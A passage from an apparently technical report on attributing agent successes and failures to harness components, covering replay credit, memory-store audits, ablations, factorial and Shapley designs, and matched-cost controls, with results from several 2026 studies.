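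Zhang then compared two training signals with earlier replay results that used three continuations per action. Scores from a Qwen2.5-72B judge had a median within-run correlation of 0.114 with replay credit (interval 0.027 to 0.168), which is small but above chance. For hindsight likelihood, the median was 0.019, which is compatible with no relationship. The judge's result may partly reflect the type of action or the stage of the run, and the evidence was too uncertain to establish that its scores did better than one shuffled copy of them.

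Another experiment tested whether the scores help to rescue failed runs. For each of 30 failures, the experiment used a score to pick one of four turns, then used the first set of replays to pick the best of four alternative actions at that turn. The success rate was measured on the second set, so an action that did well by chance in the first set wouldn't inflate the result. When hindsight likelihood was used to pick the turn, the new action succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than repeating the original action at the same turn (interval 0.6 to 20.6).

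This result doesn't by itself show that the score had found the right step, because choosing the turn at random and then picking the best alternative in the same way did almost as well. Trying several actions at a turn and keeping the best one can rescue a run without any knowledge of where it went wrong. The score's advantage over the random choice was 3.33 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3), and the judge's was 3.54 points (interval 0 to 9.0). Choosing the step by score may have helped, but 30 failures were too few to establish it.

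The effect on training was also uncertain. Zhang continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter agent for six updates, with and without hindsight information in its credit scores. Both versions started with 77 successes on 128 tasks. The version with hindsight led 72 to 70 after three updates but trailed 70 to 72 after six. In that version, rewards varied within only 7 of the 96 groups of training runs, so the signal had few opportunities to affect what the agent learned.

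## Attributing results to stored memory and other parts of the harness

Replay tests one step of one run, but some faults come from a part of the harness that acts in every run. Stored memory is among the hardest parts to examine, because an agent may write a note in one session and use it weeks later in another. If the answer is wrong, the agent may have written a bad note, the search may have missed a good one, or the model may have misused the right one. A tester can withhold or contradict a note, as with any passage, to see whether the model used it, but needs a different test to check what the agent wrote.

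### Comparing a store with the best possible one

Bhargava and Barrento (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, score a memory store before any search or answer takes place. In their example, a user asks for vegetarian meals when travelling, and later mentions being pescatarian now. A future question will ask which meal to book. The agent could store the old preference, the new one, the raw conversation, a "tombstone" that cancels the old preference, or a combined update. Each note has a storage cost and covers some of the facts that future questions will need:

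value of a store = sum over needed facts of [weight × min(1, coverage by the stored notes)]

score = value of the agent's store ÷ value of the best store within the same budget.

The cap at 1 means a second copy of a fact adds nothing. "Best" means the best choice from a fixed list of candidate notes, with at most one note per experience. A program finds this choice by exact search.

Suppose the current preference is weighted 0.6 and the fact that the old one no longer applies is weighted 0.4 (the numbers are invented), with a budget of 10 words. An agent that stores both preferences as separate five-word notes covers only the current preference, so its store is worth 0.6. A nine-word note saying that pescatarian has replaced vegetarian covers both facts and is worth 1. The agent therefore scores 0.6 out of a possible 1, and if it later books a vegetarian meal, the error could be due to what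 it wrote to memory.

In constructed tests, removing tombstones (records that a fact has lapsed) and combined updates from the candidates reduced the best possible value to between 52 and 82% of its former level, depending on the budget. Better selection therefore can't make up for an agent's inability to write tombstones.

Bhargava and Barrento also scored notes from three existing memory systems on 87 examples, after cutting each store to at most 100 words. They added each system's own notes to the candidates so that a system could get credit for a useful note that wasn't already among them.

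| System | Score when a rule keeps the notes that seem most important | Score when the best of the system's notes are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Letta | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Mem0's notes contained most of what the questions needed, but the rule for cutting them lost about half of that value. Letta lost little to the rule, so it would gain more from better notes than from a better rule. A-Mem scored zero with its full notes because even the shortest averaged 1,768 words, too long for the budget. However, the researchers cut the notes themselves, and the systems weren't built for such a small budget. The gap for Mem0 therefore shows that its notes are hard to prune, not that Mem0 discards useful ones in normal operation.

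If the store contains the needed fact, the next thing to check is the search. Scoring it is harder than scoring a document search, because a store may hold both a customer's original remark and several notes derived from it. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Same Ranking, Different Winner*, rescored saved search results. Counting only derived notes as hits, instead of only original remarks, changed the score on 83.4 to 94.0% of the queries where both existed. Accepting either kind is risky too, because a derived note may not fully support the answer. In 1,902 cases where only a derived note earned credit, a majority of five judge models found that the note fully supported the answer just 29.2% of the time. A tester should check that the retrieved note contains the needed fact, not just that it links to the right conversation.

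### Whether the history supports a stored note

A memory can also be false from the start. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) introduces DerivAudit, which checks whether a memory follows from the conversations that came before it. Liu and Zhao checked 400 memories, half from each of two collections of long conversations. They compared each memory first with the passages its writer had cited, then added up to 12 earlier passages found by search.

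| Memories supported by | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| The cited passages alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| The cited passages and earlier history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

The wider search found enough support for about 60% of the memories whose citations gave too little. A team that deleted every poorly cited memory would therefore lose many valid ones. After the search, 17 to 21% of all the memories still lacked support, although it may have missed some evidence.

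In one of these cases, the history contained two separate facts about a woman named Sharon Brown: she aspired to establish a sports academy, and her social network was supportive. The stored memory described her as actively building the academy with her network's support. Both facts came from the history, but the memory wrongly presented her aspiration as work already under way and linked two unrelated facts.

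Automatic gatekeepers didn't reliably catch such errors, admitting 59 to 90% of the unsupported memories across three models and three ways of checking. Asking for more detailed checks could also make models reject valid memories. When Liu and Zhao had the models confirm four extra details, all true, acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6% for Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% for Llama, but barely changed for Qwen.

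DerivAudit tests corroboration, because it compares a memory with its sources and not with what the agent later did. In a separate experiment, Liu and Zhao changed only the memory given to a model answering a question. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing a memory the question required raised it by 93 to nearly 100 points.

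Deleting a bad memory may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken rule can shape an agent's actions, which the agent then records and uses to derive the same rule again. The paper reports associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove it. A tester who deletes a rule and sees no change should restore the whole memory store to its state before the agent wrote the rule, then let the agent continue from there.

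### Which part of a record the agent responds to

An agent that consults its past results may respond to the recorded score, the name of the action or the position of the record. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of the same name that separates these by changing one relationship in the history at a time.

Their simplest example has two actions. The log records a score of 0.9 for A, followed by a score of 0.1 for B, and the agent chooses A. It might be choosing the action with the best average score, preferring the name "A", or taking whatever comes first in the log. The tester makes three separate changes:

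- Swap the scores, so that A has 0.1 and B has 0.9.
- Move the intact pairs, so that B with its 0.1 comes first and A with its 0.9 second.
- Rename the actions in both the log and the menu of choices, so that A becomes "B" and B becomes "A".

The table shows which action each kind of agent would choose, using the actions' original names.

| What the agent follows | Original log | Scores swapped | Pairs moved | Actions renamed |
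|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average score | A | B | A | A |
| The name "A" | A | A | A | B |
| First record | A | A | B | A |

All three agents behave identically on the original log, but each changes its choice under a different alteration. A real agent may respond to more than one alteration, so the tester needs the results of all three.

Xu and colleagues showed that this ambiguity can arise in trained systems. They trained five pairs of small memory writers, programs that turn a log into stored state, to pick the action with the highest total score. One writer in each pair added up the scores, and the other read the records in sequence. The two writers made the same choices as each other with the original history and with an empty memory. Moving intact pairs within the history never changed the adding writer's choices, but it changed 54 to 80% of the sequential writer's. These moves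 didn't alter the totals, so the correct choice stayed the same. The sequential writers had trained on histories arranged in contiguous blocks, which may explain part of their sensitivity.

They then asked GPT-6 Astra to choose among four ways of sampling data for a classification task, giving it 24 past results for each. To allow for chance, they sent every request twice and subtracted the disagreement between identical requests from the disagreement between conditions.

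| Change to the history | Resulting change in Astra's choices |
|---|---|
| Scores swapped among actions | 0.807 |
| Intact pairs moved | 0.000 |
| Actions renamed in the history and the menu | 0.000 |
| Actions renamed in the history only | 1.000 |

When the scores were visible, Astra's choices always matched the rule of picking the action with the highest average score. The last row fits that rule too, because renaming only the history attaches the scores to different actions. When the researchers hid the scores but kept readable names, renaming both the history and the menu had a small effect (0.125), so names may matter more when a log has no clear results. The researchers designed the histories so that simple rules would pick different actions, and ordinary logs may give less clear-cut results.

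In another experiment, Astra started from eight recorded trials, ran three new ones and submitted a final design. Swapping the scores among the old trials lowered its average result on a sealed test from 0.618 to 0.359 (1 is perfect), so the new trials didn't undo the effect of the false scores. Moving each old trial together with its score left the average at 0.617. On 24 programming tasks, swapped scores changed Astra's first patch 60% of the time but its final patch only 17% of the time, probably because test results exposed some of the bad patches.

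### What switching memory off misses

The usual test of a memory system compares an agent's performance with memory on and off. In ReplayLens's two-action example, an agent that chooses A by default would also choose A with its memory off. The comparison would show no effect, even though swapping the two actions' scores might change the agent's choice.

A change in memory can alter an agent's choices while barely affecting its average performance. One of the memories that Xu and colleagues gave Astra had 16 slots and discarded its oldest entries first. Average performance was 0.673 with this memory and 0.669 without any. Loading the same events in a different order lowered performance only to 0.668, but the change in choices, after the correction for chance, was 0.570. The order determined which events stayed in memory, and those events changed what Astra did. The score hardly moved because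 the choices were often about equally good. If a shop restored such a memory from a backup, its agent could behave differently and still pass its accuracy test.

An on/off comparison also can't show what to repair. Suppose the agent that issued an unrequested refund stops doing so when its memory is off. The shop could then turn memory back on and swap the stored customer ratings for refunds with those for delivery updates. If the agent sends a delivery update instead, it was following the ratings, and the shop should change how it records them. Changing the profit to a loss would similarly test the financial adviser that generalised from one profitable laptop.

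### Removing a whole component

Memory is one component among several, and a developer may also want to know what the retriever, the planner or a checking step contributes. In a single ablation, the developer removes one component from the full harness and runs the same tasks again:

effect of a component = success rate of the full harness − success rate without the component.

The developer can also start from a basic agent and add one component. The two procedures often give different estimates of a component's effect. *Asclepius* (2026) reports that a self-improving set of instructions raised a clinical agent's overall rating by 0.18 when added alone and by 0.12 when added on top of the other two components. The second gain was compatible with no effect.

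Single ablations also rank components poorly. *YouRA* (2026) removed four components of a research agent, one at a time, and each removal significantly lowered the score. But any of the differences between those drops could have been due to chance, so the test couldn't show which component mattered most.

Counting the errors a component should prevent can be more informative than the overall score. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) did this on 241 tasks in a simulated science laboratory. Removing memory increased the number of tasks with memory errors from 14 to 48, and removing a library of skill notes increased factual errors from 4 to 28. Removing the check on actions increased the errors it targets from 0 to 30, but that is partly true by design, because the check blocks those actions.

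### Retrieval and a check that help only together

Suppose the shop is considering a new retriever and a checking step. The new retriever finds the current returns policy along with outdated pages, but the writer still tends to copy an outdated one. The check compares the dates of the retrieved policies and corrects the draft, but it only works if the current policy was retrieved. The shop measures accuracy with every combination of the two (the numbers are invented).

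| | No check | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 50% | 50% |
| New retriever | 50% | 80% |

This is a factorial design, which tests the components in combination. It allows the shop to calculate the interaction, the part of the joint effect that neither component produces alone:

interaction = 80 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 30 percentage points.

| Method | New retriever | Check | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
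| Add one to the basic agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove one from the full agent | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Average over both orders of adding (Shapley value) | 15 | 15 | 30 |

A shop would reject both additions if it tried them one at a time and keep both if it removed them one at a time, though in the second case it might think it could save money by keeping only one and still gain 30 points. As with passages, the Shapley values add up to the true gain but don't show that the additions depend on each other, so the shop needs all four accuracy figures.

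Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. With 100 independent runs per combination, the effect of removing the check has a 95% interval from about 17 to 43 points. The interval for the interaction is wider, from about 11 to 49, because it includes the chance variation in all four figures.

### Designs for more components

Testing every combination of k components takes 2ᵏ harnesses, or 32 for five components. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 with Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA (multi-document questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The Shapley values below use each benchmark's success measure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

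| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Step-by-step reasoning instructions | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection after each step | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning instructions | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, an agent with only tools averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions, while an agent with all the components averaged 0.177. The effects depended on the model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072 for the 8B model and raised it by the same amount for a 70B model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, every combination tested scored almost the same.

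Only the Shapley value for tools is large enough to trust without repeated runs. Most of the 32 scores came from a single run over 100 questions. Scores for the same harness typically varied by about 0.04 between repetitions, which is more than the Shapley values of the other four components on HotpotQA. The agent with only tools scored 0.284 in that run, well above its later average, which made every addition to it look worse.

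A fractional design needs fewer runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components with 8 of the 16 combinations, the ones with an even number of components on. This keeps each component's average effect separate from the interactions between pairs, but it mixes those interactions with one another. With this design, the shop couldn't tell whether a gain came from combining retrieval with the check or planning with memory.

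Random sampling is another way to reduce the number of runs. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates Shapley values for an agent's tools from a sample of tool combinations. A developer can also replace components instead of removing them. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) swaps default modules for alternatives in every combination. This measures how much better the new module is than the default, not how much the agent needs that kind of module.

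Choosing the best version of each component separately can miss the best combination. In *Learning from Research* (2026), replacing a skills module that scored 75.4% on its own with one that scored 73.7% raised the score of the complete harness from 80.7% to 84.8%. The test had only 57 tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain.

### Matching text, attempts and cost

Adding a component usually changes several things at once. A planner adds text to the prompt, a checking step may allow another attempt, and both may add model calls. If the new version does better, these extra resources could be the cause, rather than the component's function. The control should therefore get similar resources without that function.

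| Component | Suitable control | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Equally long text with no useful plan | Did the plan's content help? |
| Checking step | The same number of retries, without the check's comments | Did the comments help, or only another attempt? |
| Retriever | Equally long irrelevant passages | Did the retrieved facts help? |
| Memory | Records of the same length from unrelated tasks | Did the relevant experience help? |

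Retries need particular care. In the earlier test on written equations, plain retries did about four-fifths as well as retries with a diagnosis.

A component can work as intended and still be a poor use of money, so cost needs a separate comparison. If a planner doubles the price of each run, the developer should also test what the basic agent achieves with the same budget, perhaps by using a better model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) notes that an agent may use few tokens because it stopped too early, so low spending isn't always a sign of efficiency.

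### A study of plans and final checks

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, used such a control to test planning. Their agents served simulated retail customers in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Some agents received a human-written plan for the task. Others received shuffled words from the shop's policy, with the same word count and label as the plan.

Across 265 matched pairs of runs, from four models and 23 tasks, the plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The effect was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. The shuffled words did no clear harm compared with no added text, so the gain probably came from the plan's content. But the result is fragile, because the interval includes zero if either of the two models that benefited most is left out. The study also does not record what the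 plans' author knew when writing them. If the author had seen the solutions, the plans may have contained more information than an ordinary planner could provide.

The other main component was a final check. After the agent finished, the same model read up to eight of the last messages and decided whether to accept the result. It couldn't look at the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes and 16 of 92 correct ones. The table comes from a related experiment with six models and 16 tasks, which includes these 229 runs.

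| Harness | Correct outcome | Wrong outcome accepted | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 37.9% | 58.3% | $0.014 |
| Plan | 48.1% | 50.2% | $0.014 |
| Shuffled words | 38.3% | 59.6% | $0.014 |
| Final check | 40.2% | 21.0% | $0.016 |
| Plan, final check, memory, repair and tool controls | 35.9% | 18.3% | $0.074 |

The final check can't have raised the share of correct outcomes, because it ran after the benchmark had scored them. The 2.3-point gap between the basic agent and the agent with the check must come from chance or from differences in which runs the researchers completed. Other small gaps in that column could have the same causes. The full harness included the plan but did no better than the basic agent on correct outcomes, and the design can't show which of the harness's other parts cancelled the plan's benefit.

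Zhang and colleagues combine the outcomes into a single value:

net value = V × gain in correct outcomes + L × reduction in accepted errors − added cost,

where V is the value of a correct outcome and L is the loss from accepting a wrong one. When L is small, the plan is worth more, and when L is large, the check is. However, the formula still counts a correct outcome as a success if the check rejects it, so it overstates the check's value to a shop that would have to redo that work. It also doesn't repair any damage, since a refund that the agent has already issued stays issued after the check rejects the run.

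All these comparisons hold the model fixed, so they measure what a component adds to a given model. They don't divide the agent's success into a model's share and a harness's share. The plan's effect also depended on the model. Qwen and Kimi had similar success rates without a plan (10.2% and 11.6%), but the plan added 13.3 points for Qwen and had no detectable effect for Kimi. *When Agents Fail*, which combines different models with different harnesses, similarly finds that the ranking of harnesses changes with the model and the benchmark. SafeActBench ran each model in two harnesses, which allows the same kind of comparison.

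### A harness that can play without a language model

*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) describes a harness in which the language model is optional. The agent played a version of Battleship on an 8 × 8 board. It had 40 shots and could ask up to 15 questions about where the ships were, and its observations were wrong 10% of the time. The first layer tracks the ships' probable positions and fires at the square most likely to contain one. The planning layer chooses the shot or question that should narrow down the possibilities most. A reflection layer changes the strategy after poor predictions, and in the last version a language model may write that change. Each version played 54 games.

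| Version | Turns that called a language model | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Position tracking | 0% | 50.0% |
| With planning | 0% | 74.1% |
| With reflection installed but switched off | 0% | 57.4% |
| With reflection switched on | 0% | 55.6% |
| With changes written by a language model | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 nano without the harness layers | 100% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 mini without the harness layers | 100% | 77.8% |

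Jung and Son conclude that planning accounts for most of the agent's performance and that the language model has a small remaining role. The 24.1-point gain from planning is probably real. The 95% intervals for the two win rates overlap slightly (37.1 to 62.9% and 61.1 to 83.9%), although Jung and Son state that they don't. But an approximate interval for the difference, treating the games as independent, is 6 to 42 points, which excludes zero.

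It is less clear that planning itself caused the whole gain. The agent with position tracking asked no questions, while the agent with planning asked about 12 per game. Jung and Son say the planner chooses and times its questions carefully, but they didn't test an agent that asked 12 questions at random, which would show how much of the gain comes from having more information.

The reflection layer also shows that switching a component off may not restore the earlier harness. Installing the layer changed the rules for asking questions, and the average number of questions fell from 11.9 to 8.0. The win rate dropped by 16.7 points even with reflection switched off, so anyone comparing the planning version with the reflection version would have mistaken the effect of the new question rules for an effect of reflection.

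The language model's role appears small partly because Jung and Son added it last, to a harness that could already play. The version with a small model won one game fewer than the version before it. But GPT-5 mini, deciding every move without the harness layers, won about as many games as the planning harness did without a language model. Either was enough for good play, so whichever is added second will seem to add little, like a second passage that states the same fact as the first. A fair division of credit would also need results for GPT-5 mini combined with the planner. Ordinary software can replace more of the model in a game with clear rules and calculable probabilities than in a conversation with a customer.

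### Average effects and single runs

An average effect doesn't show what a component did in a particular run. Suppose the shop's new check raises accuracy from 50% to 80% over 100 questions. According to its log, the check corrected 33 wrong drafts, spoiled 3 right ones and approved the other 64 unchanged. The average effect is 30 percentage points, but in those 64 runs the check had no effect on the answer.

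A component can also matter in individual runs even when its average effect is close to zero. On some boards, reflection changed Jung and Son's measure of shooting accuracy by as much as 0.14 in either direction, but the average change was −0.001. In one game, the agent won with reflection on and ran out of shots with it off. Jung and Son attribute this to a trigger that fires at the right time on some boards and at the wrong time on others. This is reasonable, but each board had only three games per version, so chance probably contributed.

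The log is enough to identify the effect of a check that runs once, at the end, and records what it changed. A plan or a memory enters at the start and can influence every later step, so finding its role in one run requires replaying the run from the point where it entered, using neutral text of the same length as the comparison.
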